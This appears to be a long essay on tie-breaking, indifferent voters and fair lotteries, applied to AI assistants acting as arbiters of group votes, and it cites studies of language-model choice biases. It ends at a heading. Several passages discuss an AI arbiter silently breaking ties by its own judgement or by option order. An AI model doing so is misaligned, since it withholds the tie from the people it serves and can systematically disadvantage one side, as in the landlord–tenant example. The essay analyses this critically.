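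Some facts are clearly fair to use. If the steakhouse is closed that night, it was never a real option, and the friends would need to know that even if all six had voted for it. If they said beforehand that they wanted somewhere cheap, an assistant that compares prices is applying their own standard. What the ballots express also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a ballot can record a personal preference or a judgement about the candidates. If the friends were judging which restaurant could seat six, and only the café can, then three of them were wrong and the assistant can correct them.

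The case is different if the assistant picks the café because plant-based food is healthier. The friends knew what each place served, and three of them chose steak anyway. The assistant is reconsidering something the voters have already weighed, and its own view decides the result. In effect it has a seventh ballot that counts only when the other six tie. Ruth's casting vote in the house worked the same way, except that the housemates had given it to her.

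One person who is torn between two restaurants can sensibly go to the one with slightly better reviews. Such a small consideration is less convincing as a tie-breaker for a group, because the friends may disagree about which one should count. The steakhouse might have better reviews, while the café might be a shorter walk. An arbiter that looks for a reason after seeing the tie can find one for either side, so having a reason shows very little. This problem mostly goes away if the group chose the criterion before voting or accepts it afterwards.

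The hardest case is probably the one where a friend is vegan. Her ballot counts the same as that of someone who mildly prefers steak, because a ballot that only names a favourite can't show how much is at stake for each voter. An assistant that knows she is vegan should surely tell the group and let them reconsider, and many groups would change their minds at once. Although the friends would very likely agree that her need outweighs their preferences, an assistant that just answers "the café" has decided this for them without asking.

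A tester can blank out the options' descriptions, or swap them, to check whether they affect an assistant's pick in a tied vote. The tester also has to check whether the prompt contains information that settles the choice. If the prompt states that the friends want the cheaper place and lists a lower price for the café, then "the café" is a correct answer even when the vote is split three–three.

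## Indifferent voters

A ballot that asks only for a favourite has no room for a voter without one. Suppose four of the ten housemates choose the dishwasher, two choose the sofa, and four leave the space beside their names blank:

- Lena would be equally happy with either.
- Tom has thought hard about it and can't rank them. The dishwasher would save him chores and the sofa would let him have friends round, and he doesn't think these come out equal either.
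- Mei has no opinion, because she hasn't looked at the prices or the sizes.
- Sam was away and never saw the question.

Of the four voters who left blanks, only Lena is indifferent. The margin is 4 − 2 = 2 however an arbiter labels the blanks, but the four would respond to different things. Information might give Mei a preference, and a text message might get Sam to vote. A small discount on the dishwasher should win Lena over, but Tom may still be stuck.

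### The small-improvement test

The difference between Lena and Tom comes from a well-known argument about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts a 1986 example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but Raz thought it wouldn't.

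The philosopher Ruth Chang later named this the Small Improvement Argument. Let A+ be a slightly better version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then be better than B as well.

A version about preferences is older than the one about value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ballots usually record preferences, so an arbiter needs this version. It could ask Lena whether she'd choose the dishwasher if it came with a £10 voucher, and then ask the same about the sofa. If she chooses whichever item comes with the voucher, she was probably indifferent. If Tom wants the voucher but still can't choose, he wasn't indifferent.

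The test is more conclusive for Tom than for Lena. A failed improvement rules out exact equality, but a successful one doesn't quite prove it, since £10 may have been enough to settle a comparison that was only slightly unclear. A smaller voucher would make the test more precise, as long as voters still cared about it.

Philosophers disagree about what a failed improvement shows. Raz concluded that the options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argued for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. One of Chang's examples compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang finds it implausible that one small step up the series could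 make comparison impossible, so concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Boot rejects the case for parity and agrees with Raz. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness, arguing that one of the three ordinary relations holds but it's indeterminate which. Another possibility is that Tom may not know enough, which would make his case closer to Mei's than he thinks.

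An arbiter doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it shouldn't record Tom as indifferent. Suppose the house adds a better dishwasher at the same price. Tom prefers it to the basic one and still can't rank either against the sofa. If the arbiter enters "can't rank" as "equal", Tom's ballot has the basic dishwasher level with the sofa, the sofa level with the better dishwasher, and the better dishwasher above the basic one. No ranking fits all three. (Hosseini and colleagues kept equal ranks and missing comparisons apart in their prompts.)

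Sometimes a narrower question helps. In the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, Chang holds that every comparison is made in some respect, so even chalk and cheese are comparable as housewarming gifts. Tom can probably say which purchase would save him more time. That answer isn't a vote, though, because the house didn't ask about time saved.

### What an equal first place is worth

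Lena has no preference among any of the options. With three or more options, a voter can also be indifferent between two and still care a great deal about another. Suppose nine people vote, and four put a first, three put b first, and two rank b and c equal first. An arbiter that counts first places has to decide how to count those last two ballots.

| Treatment of the two equal rankings | a | b | c | Result |
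|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 | 3 | 0 | a wins |
| Give half a vote to each option | 4 | 4 | 1 | a and b tie |
| Give a full vote to each option | 4 | 5 | 2 | b wins |

The same nine ballots give a win for a, a tie, or a win for b, depending on which of the three conventions is used. All three treat the voters alike and the options alike, so anonymity and neutrality give no basis for choosing among them.

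There is still a good case for b. The two voters are indifferent between b and c, but both prefer b to a, and b beats a by five to four in a direct comparison. Dropping their ballots discards their preference for b over a. Splitting their votes counts it at half strength, although nothing on the ballots suggests that it is half as strong. In the contest between a and b, each person still counts once under full credit, though supporters of a could object that the total comes to eleven votes from nine people.

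A form that accepts only one name doesn't avoid the problem. If both voters write b, b beats a five to four. If one writes b and the other writes c, a and b tie. If both write c, a beats b four to three. The voters like b and c equally, but their choice between them decides whether a, which they like less, wins, and nobody could tell this from the forms.

### A majority of whom?

An arbiter choosing between two options still has to decide whether to count people who take no side in the total, even though there are no equal first places to divide up. Four housemates want the dishwasher, two want the sofa and four have left their votes blank. The dishwasher wins under relative majority because more people prefer it than prefer the sofa. Absolute majority requires more than half of all the voters, which here means six, so neither option wins.

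May's theorem supports relative majority, under which a lead of one vote is enough to win, however many voters are indifferent. Suppose an absolute majority rule declares a tie whenever neither option gets six votes. If each option has three votes and four voters are indifferent, the result is a tie. If one indifferent voter then switches to the dishwasher, May's condition of positive responsiveness requires the dishwasher to win, but the rule still declares a tie because the dishwasher has only four votes. The house might reasonably want six votes before spending shared money. In that case, an arbiter should report that the dishwasher leads but has fallen short of six votes, because "it's a tie" would be false.

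A middle option is to require a majority of those who replied. Lena, Tom and Mei replied without choosing and Sam didn't reply, so the total is nine and the dishwasher needs five votes. Here it falls short whether or not Sam is counted. With five supporters, it would pass without Sam in the total and fail with Sam included, which is one practical reason to distinguish "no opinion" from "did not vote".

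Formal votes are often on a motion, such as "Shall we buy the dishwasher?", where a defeat leaves things as they are. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies groups that vote on whether to replace their own voting rule, and uses two conventions for voters who are indifferent between the rules. Under the first, status-quo precedence, indifferent voters vote against the motion. If all four blanks in the house meant indifference, a 4–2 lead would become a 4–6 defeat. Gafni considers this convention natural in the short term, because people without a preference tend to lean towards what they already have. The second convention lets indifferent voters vote either way and calls a voting rule stable only if no combination of their votes would replace it. Some rules are stable under the first convention but not the second.

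An arbiter can use the second convention as a check. The house result could be anything from 8–2 for the dishwasher to 4–6 against it, so the outcome depends on how the arbiter treats the blanks. If seven housemates had said yes, the result would have been the same however the arbiter treated the other three, and it wouldn't need a convention.

Counting indifferent voters for the status quo violates neutrality. Gafni defends this on the grounds that an existing rule and a proposed replacement aren't interchangeable. The defence is weaker when the choice is between a dishwasher and a sofa, because neither is the status quo. An assistant that falls back on "buy nothing" has introduced a third option.

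Relative majority and status-quo precedence are two of many possible conventions. In *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*, Basile, Rao and Rao (2020) counted the rules for two options that always produce a winner, treat voters alike and ensure that no voter can gain by misreporting a preference. There are n + 2 such rules, each with a fixed quota, if all n voters must take a side, but 2ⁿ⁺¹ if voters may be indifferent. For ten housemates, allowing indifference raises the number of rules from 12 to 2,048.

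The extra rules use a sequence of quotas. If there are too many indifferent voters for either side to meet the first quota, the next one applies, and if every quota fails, the result is a default. In an example with eleven voters, a change from the status quo needs five supporters, or only two if fewer than seven people oppose it. With four for the change and seven against, the status quo stays. If one of the seven becomes indifferent, the vote is four to six and the change passes. Few groups would want this rule, but it shows how much the number of indifferent voters can affect a result, even under a rule that nobody can manipulate.

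These rules always pick a winner, even when every voter is indifferent. In that case, half of the rules pick one option and half pick the other. None of them can be neutral, because swapping the names of the options leaves every ballot unchanged when everyone is indifferent, so a neutral rule cannot pick either. The impossibility for even-sized groups choosing between two options therefore extends to groups of every size once voters may be indifferent.

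### Ties in odd-sized groups

Suppose three voters are each equally likely to favour A, favour B or be indifferent, independently of one another. There are 3³ = 27 equally likely profiles. In one of them all three voters are indifferent. In six of them one voter favours A, one favours B and one is indifferent, because there are 3 × 2 × 1 ways to hand out the three roles. The chance of a tie is therefore

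(1 + 6) / 27 = 7/27 ≈ 26%.

For n voters who are each indifferent with probability q and otherwise equally likely to favour either option, the chance is

Σₖ n! / (k! k! (n − 2k)!) × ((1 − q)/2)²ᵏ × qⁿ⁻²ᵏ,

where k is the number of voters on each side and runs from 0 to n/2, rounded down.

| Chance that a voter is indifferent | 3 voters | 10 voters | 11 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24.6% | 0% |
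| 10% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| One third | 25.9% | 15.2% | 14.5% |
| One half | 31.3% | 17.6% | 16.8% |

A little indifference makes ties more common in a house of eleven and less common in a house of ten. When ten people all take a side, the margin can only be an even number, so zero comes up often. If exactly one of them is indifferent, the margin is odd and a tie is impossible. At an indifference rate of one in three, ties are about equally common in both houses.

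A form that forces everyone to choose would hide all of these ties in the group of three. In six of the seven tied profiles, one indifferent voter would have to pick a side, and that pick would decide the vote. This wouldn't matter much if indifferent voters picked at random, since neither option would gain in the long run, but it would matter more if something unrelated to the vote pushed their picks in one direction.

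### Language models in the place of indifferent voters

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate people, such as survey respondents or experimental subjects. Some of the simulated people will have no preference, and the model has to act accordingly. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this.

In a typical prompt, they described a user who prefers variable outcomes to stable ones when the expected value is the same. They then asked which of two phone cases the user would fit, one in strong tangerine and one in washed pewter, with the same price, fit and grip. They asked again after reversing the user's attitude to risk, and measured how far the answer moved. With two options, the measure is

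S = |P(tangerine, risk-taking user) − P(tangerine, cautious user)|,

averaged over different orders and labels for the options. They counted a shift whenever S was above 0.15. A model that chose tangerine 70% of the time for the risk-taker and 40% for the cautious user would score 0.30.

If the prompt leaves out the user's taste in colour, a shift isn't an error, because the model may be inferring that risk-takers like bright things. Ren and colleagues therefore compared two further versions, one stating a strong preference for muted or for vivid finishes and the other stating that the user "has no consistent leaning in colour saturation". For the neutral user, a model could choose pewter every time and score zero, as long as it did so for both attitudes to risk. It didn't have to choose each case half the time.

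They ran this on 477 test cases, called worlds, each about either colour and risk or sound and patience. The five open models have 24 to 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026.

| Model | Worlds with a shift, no preference | Worlds with a shift, strong preference | Question texts with a shift, no preference (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 180 (37.7%) | 6 (1.3%) | 20 |
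| Qwen3-32B | 248 (52.0%) | 17 (3.6%) | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 285 (59.7%) | 0 | 27 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 288 (60.4%) | 8 (1.7%) | 30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 364 (76.3%) | 8 (1.7%) | 34 |

Ren and colleagues call the difference between the two conditions the neutrality gap. The last column counts by question text because the 477 worlds reuse only 40 texts, which makes them much less independent than 477 separate questions would be. The gap remains when counted this way. It also appeared in a further trial with 160 new questions, in which Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller and newer model, replaced Qwen2.5-32B. Stating no preference left shifts on 51% to 81% of the questions, while stating a preference left at most one shift in 320 comparisons per model.

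The wording "no consistent leaning" might have explained the gap, since it could describe someone whose taste changes from day to day, or even someone like Tom. The new trial's questions explicitly described the user as indifferent between the two kinds of finish, and the gap remained.

How often the models shifted varied with the subject. On vivid against muted colours, every model shifted on all 40 of the new questions. On red against blue at equal saturation, OLMo-2 shifted on none and Gemma-2 on 39. The associations between traits and tastes clearly matter, and the statement of neutrality mostly fails to cancel them. In the original worlds, there were 1,240 cases where a model shifted substantially both with and without that statement, and the two shifts went in the same direction in 1,237 of them.

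The models' choices often shifted even when they could correctly report that the user was indifferent. Ren and colleagues showed them the same description and options and asked either which preference the description stated or which option the user would choose. In 515 of 800 comparisons on the new questions, and 161 of 240 on the older ones, a model reported the user's indifference with at least 90% accuracy but its choices still shifted. Checking only whether a model had registered the indifference would not have revealed any of these shifts.

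An investment experiment shows how this can distort a result. The models chose between two funds for users with no colour preference, and the prompt explained that the brochure colours were random. When the riskier fund had the vivid brochure, changing the user from cautious to risk-taking raised the chance of choosing that fund by 95 percentage points on average. With the colours swapped, the rise was 69.5 points. This average gap of 25.5 points came from three of the five models, while the other two showed almost no gap or a slightly reversed one. Qwen3 and Gemma-2 were two of the three, even though they correctly reported the user's colour neutrality at least 97% of the time.

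Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the moment when the model compares the options. Blocking its access to the risk description at that point cut the shifts by 72% to 88%. A stated colour preference leaves that access open but favours one option so strongly that the risk description hardly matters. A statement of indifference favours neither option, so even a weak association can decide the choice. The failure is hard to repair because blocking all access to the risk description also removed nearly all of its effect on questions about risk, where it was supposed to influence the answer.

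Two of the models still showed shifts on 30% to 90% of the question texts when told to take the first option if the user was indifferent. Adding "indifferent" as a possible answer either left the shifts large or, with OLMo-2, removed most of the model's response to risk on questions about risk.

These experiments put the model in the position of a single voter. No prompt contained a group's ballots or asked for a count, so the results can't show whether the same models would report a five–five split or break the tie without saying so. The experiments also concern an imagined user's indifference, which is separate from the model's own indifference. Researchers look for the latter by changing the order of the options. Ren and colleagues also tested newer systems, including GPT-5.5, and found that a risk-seeking profile shifted their choices on matters of style. Those prompts didn't state the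 user's taste in style, so they don't measure the neutrality gap. The study had no human subjects, and people who don't care which phone case they get may also choose based on something irrelevant.

When an AI agent has to choose a phone case for an indifferent user, its choice hardly matters because the user loses nothing either way, but in a vote its choice can hurt the other voters. Suppose eight housemates are split evenly between a dishwasher and a sofa, and two more are indifferent but send AI agents that have to choose. The housemates' preferences are tied, but if each agent independently has a 70% chance of picking the dishwasher, the dishwasher wins 49% of the time, the sofa wins 9% of the time, and the vote is tied 42% of the time.

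Adding more agents doesn't cancel out a lean that they all share. Ren and colleagues show that when n independent simulated users each choose one option with probability ½ + δ, the chance that a majority chooses it is at least about Φ(2δ√n) for large n, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a lean of five percentage points, the formula gives 84% with 100 users and 99.9% with 1,000, so in a large simulation of indifferent people, a majority would almost certainly choose the option the agents lean toward.

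The models in this study were much better at reporting that a user was indifferent than at acting on it, so the obvious remedy is to let an agent report "indifferent" instead of choosing, and ordinary code could then enter a zero. That would work for Lena, who can tell her agent that she doesn't mind. Inferring her indifference from old messages would be harder, and the study didn't test it.

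## What an arbiter may do with a tie

Letting agents report "indifferent" keeps the count accurate, but the count can still be tied five–five. No rule can then use only the ballots, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike and name one winner, so the arbiter has to give up at least one of these four properties.

| Response | Keeps anonymity | Keeps neutrality | Names one winner |
|---|---|---|---|
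| Report the tied options, or hand the choice back | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draw lots | Yes | Yes, in the chances | Yes, by chance |
| Keep the status quo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use a casting vote | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apply a second criterion | Yes | Yes | Unless that ties too |

The last row assumes that the arbiter applies the criterion to every voter and every option in the same way.

### Reporting the tie and handing it back

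An arbiter can simply report the tie, for example by saying "five of you want each", but this adds no information beyond the ballots. It can go further and hand the choice back by asking the housemates how they want to settle it. In both cases, the ten housemates still have to make the decision they wanted help with.

The delay can be worthwhile because the list of options may have been too short. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, points out that people can share some things they can't cut in half, for example by using a parking space on alternate days. The housemates could buy the dishwasher now and the sofa in the spring. If an arbiter breaks the tie at once, people are less likely to think of such options.

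In practice the reply goes to the housemate who typed in the ballots, who might treat it as permission to choose. A reply such as "You're split five–five, so the ten of you need to agree on a method" is a little harder to read that way.

### Drawing lots

The philosopher John Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice between people. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains the answer. It starts from claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because we owe it to that person. Fairness requires treating equal claims equally. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, there are three things to do with it:

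1. Give it to nobody. This is perfectly fair, and usually a waste.
2. Draw lots. The chances are equal but the results aren't, so this is partly fair.
3. Give it to one of them outright. Neither the chances nor the results are equal, so this is the least fair.

A lottery is therefore second best, and worth holding only if the good matters enough to outweigh the unequal result. It doesn't in one of Piller's examples, where children who want different Sunday outings refuse a lottery because each would rather stay at home than see a sibling win. Housemates might feel the same about the sofa, so an arbiter should ask whether they want a lottery before holding one.

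This account also explains why a coin toss suits a tie and not a 6–4 vote. Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that if you can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but you should save the five because the greater good overrides fairness. Similar reasoning would let six housemates outvote four. A five–five split removes that reason for overriding fairness. Comparing purchases to rescues is open to challenge, since housemates don't owe each other a sofa, but people who all paid into the same fund can at least claim an equal say in spending it.

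Philosophers disagree about what the losers get out of a lottery. Saunders thinks a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, and a substitute for the thing at stake. Piller replies that Broome's argument doesn't need this claim. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a group gets a dishwasher or a sofa. Having a 50% chance of the dishwasher isn't like having half of it, because after the toss one side still gets everything it wanted. Equal chances matter because they are a way of treating people equally. On this view, if the sofa supporters lose, they have received nothing, but they can't complain that the dishwasher supporters had a better chance.

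Saunders requires only that nobody has good reason to think one result of the lottery more likely, so a biased coin will do if the people calling it don't know which way it's biased. A language model that writes "I tossed a coin and it came up heads" is a poor substitute, because nobody can check whether it tossed anything, and the order of the options may have influenced its choice of "heads". Once everyone knows which result stands for the sofa, the housemates can toss their own coin or the assistant can run a random number generator.

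Many people dislike chance in elections. *The Australian Vote* (Morton, 2025) describes an early system for electing several candidates at once, which transferred a winner's surplus votes by drawing ballots at random. Objections to the randomness led to a method that transfers a fraction of every ballot instead, which Tasmania first used in 1896.

Some Australian electoral rules break ties by lot only as a last resort. When two candidates tie for last place in a count of ranked ballots, officials eliminate whoever was behind at the most recent count where their totals differed, a method called a countback. If the two were level at every count, an official draws lots.

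Suppose the household casts five first-choice votes for the dishwasher, four for the sofa and one for the freezer. The freezer is eliminated, its supporter's ballot moves to the sofa, and the count is tied 5–5. A countback then eliminates the sofa because it trailed 5–4 in the first count. This preserves anonymity and neutrality, although the freezer supporter might ask why a second choice should count for less when the totals are level. The original vote between two purchases has no earlier count, so under this rule the arbiter draws lots immediately.

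### Lotteries with more than two options

A coin won't settle a three-way cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend a rule that assigns a probability to each option. Let M be the table of margins between every pair of options, and let π be a lottery, meaning a list of probabilities for the options. Then π is a maximal lottery if

πᵀMπ′ ≥ 0 for every lottery π′.

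If you draw one option from π and another from any rival lottery, the margin between them doesn't favour the rival's option on average. An option that beats every other one-on-one gets probability 1. In the symmetric cycle among three voters, each option gets probability 1/3.

The nine-voter cycle from earlier had margins of 3 for a over b, 5 for b over c and 1 for c over a. Its maximal lottery gives a 5/9, b 1/9 and c 3/9. The lottery's average margin against b is 5/9 × 3 − 3/9 × 5 = 0, and its average margins against a and c are also zero. But the ballots still distinguish the three options, and dropping the narrowest majority would elect a. Someone who favours that rule could fairly ask why c should have a one-in-three chance.

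When two options are exactly tied, every entry in M is zero, so every lottery between them is maximal under the definition, including one that always picks the dishwasher. To get a fair coin toss, the arbiter must also require neutrality.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries for training language models. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a scoring model on people's comparisons between answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that if three people's rankings of red, green and blue form a cycle, randomness in training would probably give one colour a slightly higher score, and the finished model would favour it without good reason. If so, training can silently break a tie before any user asks a question. A model that gave each colour a third of the time would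 be more even-handed, but a user who received the answer "blue" still wouldn't know there had been a tie.

### The status quo and the casting vote

Some groups prefer a fixed rule to a random draw. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) compares two such rules that legislatures use. It lists the United States Senate, the Australian House of Representatives and Japan's National Diet as bodies with a casting vote, and the British House of Commons, the New Zealand House of Representatives and the Australian Senate as bodies where a tied vote leaves things as they are.

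The comparison uses responsiveness, the probability that the result matches a given voter's preference. Whatever the probabilities of the different profiles, a robust rule gives at least one voter a responsiveness above one half, and a weakly robust rule gives at least one voter a responsiveness of one half or more. Nakada and colleagues prove that when an even number of people vote and everyone takes a side, no anonymous rule with a fixed result for each profile is robust. Majority rule with a casting vote is robust, but it is not anonymous because one voter has the power to break ties. If majority rule keeps the status quo in a tie instead, it is anonymous but only weakly robust.

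Suppose the house always splits five–five, with all 252 such profiles equally likely. If one option is the status quo and wins every tie, each housemate is on the winning side half the time. If Ruth has the casting vote, she always wins, and each of the other nine wins only four times in nine, because four of them are on her side in any tie. The average is one half under both rules. The casting vote counts as robust only because Ruth does so well, while everyone else does slightly worse than under the status quo. Robustness is therefore a weak argument that the casting vote is fair.

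Drawing lots also gives every housemate a responsiveness of exactly one half, so it isn't robust either. After a tied vote, though, drawing lots gives each of the ten housemates an even chance of winning, while the status quo rule gives five of them a certain win and the other five no chance.

There are still good reasons to use either rule. Keeping the status quo violates neutrality, but a group can agree in advance that a change should have a majority behind it. A casting vote ends every deadlock and makes a known person answerable for the result.

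The person with the casting vote may come from outside the group. Nakada and colleagues treat an outside presiding officer as an extra voter whose weight is close to zero but still enough to decide every tie. An assistant that breaks ties by its own judgement has the same power without having been appointed to the role.

### Strength of preference as a second criterion

Saunders raises a problem for separating equal claims by looking for a further difference between them. If the difference is relevant, the claims weren't equal, and if it's irrelevant, using it is unfair. So if an arbiter finds a relevant second criterion, its first count left something out.

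One obvious way to break the tie is by how much people care. Suppose each housemate rates both purchases out of ten. The five dishwasher supporters give the dishwasher 8 and the sofa 5, while the five sofa supporters give the sofa 9 and the dishwasher 2. The sofa looks like the better choice, with a total of 70 to the dishwasher's 50, because the dishwasher supporters care less about the difference.

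This works only if people report their ratings honestly. Once the housemates know that ratings will break the tie, all ten have a reason to give their favourite 10 and the other option 0. If they all do, each option totals 50 and they are still tied. Nakada and colleagues cite a result by Schmitz and Tröger that fits this pattern. In a symmetric setting, simple majority maximises total satisfaction among rules that give people no reason to misreport how strongly they feel.

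Making people pay can discourage exaggeration. Saunders considers an auction in which the winner's bid compensates the loser. The sofa supporters might offer the others £100 to give way, and if the others wouldn't match it, both sides could be content. Saunders finds the auction most defensible when neither side has a strong right to what they are bidding for, as when two people find a casket on a beach. The auction works badly when some people have much less money, because the poorest housemates could lose every tie they care about.

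### Is a silent pick harmless?

All these methods need some explanation, and the person who asked "What should we do?" may just want an answer. The best defence of breaking a tie silently is that the options have equal support. Five people will be pleased and five disappointed whichever option the assistant names, so it may as well name one and spare the group a discussion.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave a philosophical basis for this in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they say that we choose when our preferences between the options determine what we take, and pick when we are indifferent and have no reason to take one option over another. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of identical sweets, from which you may take only one and would rather have one than none. People in that position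 still take a sweet, although Leibniz had written that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone holds that picking can be as desirable as choosing in the right circumstances, and distinguishes it from a formal lottery such as a coin toss.

The comparison works if all ten housemates are indifferent, because any pick is then harmless and there is little to disclose. In a five–five split, nobody is indifferent. The margin is zero because ten real preferences cancel out, and five people lose whichever option the arbiter picks, whereas nobody loses when a person picks from the bowl.

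The defender can accept this and still reply that five people had to lose. That reply is strong for a single vote, but it fails when the same people keep losing.

Suppose a mediation service asks panels of four to vote on disputes between landlords and tenants, and 1,000 panels split two–two. An AI arbiter settles each of these disputes without disclosing that the panel tied. The form always lists the landlord's proposal first, and the arbiter picks the first option 65% of the time. (The 65% is invented, though researchers have measured position bias in language models.) Landlords can expect to win 650 of the 1,000 disputes.

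A fair coin would give landlords about 500 wins, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 650 is far beyond what chance would explain. Compared with the coin, the order of two lines on a form moved about 150 cases from tenants to landlords. By the defender's measure this did no harm, because every pick satisfied exactly two panel members. A tenant who reads only one decision also finds nothing wrong, since a fair coin would have gone against half the tenants anyway.

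Bachmann and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns by checking whether a system systematically disregards some group across many decisions. Saunders explains why such a pattern is unfair with the example of a school that has one place and two equally qualified applicants, a white child and a black child. The black child can reasonably reject a policy of always admitting the white child. The policy gives everyone an equal chance if you imagine not knowing which child you will be, but real applicants do know, just as tenants know that they are tenants.

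On Saunders's view of biased coins, the service could also argue that each pick was a fair lottery if nobody knew that the arbiter leaned towards the first option. That defence fails once someone tests the arbiter, and a landlords' association has good reason to do so. Randomising the order of the proposals on the form would help more. If the landlord's proposal came first in a random half of the 1,000 cases, landlords would win 65% of those and 35% of the rest, or 500 in all.

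Disclosure alone wouldn't change the 650 ties that go to the landlord, but it would let tenants find the ties and count who won them. The service would also have to describe its method, and no tenant would agree to a rule that gives the landlord a 65% chance of winning a tie.

Even so, an arbiter need not announce every tie. If six friends split three–three on a film, they can change their minds after ten minutes, and next week's split will probably be different. They may also have given the assistant permission to choose by saying "just pick one". An assistant that orders fifty lunches would be tiresome if it reported every tie between two sandwiches, but it could state its method once at the start.

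An arbiter has a weaker case for staying silent about a tie than for picking an option, because "you're split, so I just picked one" takes a second to read. Leaving that sentence out on film night is a small fault at most. But a company whose assistant settles a million film nights has a small version of the landlord problem if the people typing tend to put their own favourite first. The assistant can't see that pattern from one conversation, so the company has to check for it.

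### Unequal stakes and violated rights

The landlord case rests on the assumption that anonymity and neutrality are standards of fairness, and both have critics. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always the right requirement for AI systems, because a decision may affect some people much more than others. They also note that a system satisfies anonymity if it ignores everyone. An arbiter that always names the first option, for example, would satisfy it.

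Suppose ten neighbours split evenly between repairing the lift and repainting the stairs, and one of the lift's supporters uses a wheelchair. Saunders would call a coin toss fair because each side has an equal chance, but adds that a fair lottery between very unequal claims need not be just. Piller reports Broome's solution, which is to weight the lottery so that each claim's chance matches its strength. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, giving the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance seems wrong.

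Piller answers that Broome's theory favours satisfying the stronger claim outright when two claims differ greatly in strength, and a weighted lottery when they are nearly equal. In Piller's example, two colleagues finish a job early but only one can go home, and one of them did slightly more of the work. The lift seems closer to Hooker's case, so the neighbours should probably just repair it.

An arbiter can give greater stakes more weight and still preserve anonymity if it receives each person's stake along with their ballot and ignores whose they are. If two neighbours exchanged both their ballots and their stakes, the result would be the same. The difficulty is deciding how large each stake is.

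The objection to neutrality is that some options shouldn't have equal standing. Those options should be excluded before the vote, and neutrality can still apply to the rest. Suppose five housemates want a camera in Sam's bedroom and five don't. It would be plainly wrong to give the camera a half chance by tossing a coin, but a 9–1 vote wouldn't justify the camera either, so the tie isn't the source of the problem. Broome's theory also gives no reason for a lottery here, because the housemates have no claim to see into Sam's bedroom and so there are no competing claims to balance.

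An arbiter could misuse its power to exclude options. A housemate who regards a dishwasher as basic hygiene might say that buying the sofa instead violates everyone's right to clean plates, and an assistant could reach a similar conclusion. An arbiter that excludes an option should therefore give its reason with the count, so the housemates can dispute the exclusion.

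## Do language models report ties?

Before an arbiter can toss a coin or hand a choice back, it has to detect the tie and report it. No published study seems to have tested this with an exactly tied vote among people. The evidence comes instead from ties within one person's ranking, conflicts between two people's ratings, and choices between two patients where many people would rather flip a coin. The share of replies that acknowledge that there is no single answer ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the task and the model.

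### A tie at the cut-off

Hosseini and colleagues came closest to the voting case by asking models for one person's top k items. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OSS-120B rankings of 50 items, with brackets around the items that the person ranked equal, and chose k so that the cut-off fell inside a tied group.

Suppose Omar ranks tea first, coffee and cocoa tied for second, and water last. If someone asks a model for his top two drinks, tea belongs on the list, but the ranking doesn't place coffee or cocoa above the other. The model can break the tie by listing two drinks or keep the tied pair together by listing three. Hosseini and colleagues also asked models directly whether one of the tied items belonged to the top k. In one version, the model could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". In another, it had to list the top items first and then answer "yes" or "no".

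| Model | Kept the tied group whole in a list | Answered "uncertain" when allowed to | Answered "yes" when "uncertain" was available | Answered "yes" when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| OSS-120B | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 63% | 37% | 90% |

Each model answered about 30 questions of each type, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 in the first column is only three answers and could easily be due to chance. The gap between either of them and Gemini is much too large to be due to chance.

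Breaking the tie in a list isn't clearly a mistake, because the prompt asked for two drinks in a fixed list format that left little room to mention the tie. The first column therefore doesn't measure the tie-report rate, which is the share of truly tied cases in which a model says there is a tie. Answering "Yes" is also defensible, since coffee is joint second and many people would count that as being in the top two.

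The answers still depended heavily on the wording. Gemini never kept a tied group whole when it only had to list the top items, but it said "yes" every time the question named one of them. A "yes" could mean that the model keeps the group whole once the question names an item, which is how Hosseini and colleagues read the last column, or that it breaks the tie in favour of whichever item the question mentions. An arbiter that broke ties this way could say yes to both "Did the sofa win?" and "Did the dishwasher win?"

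### Counting ballots that contain ties

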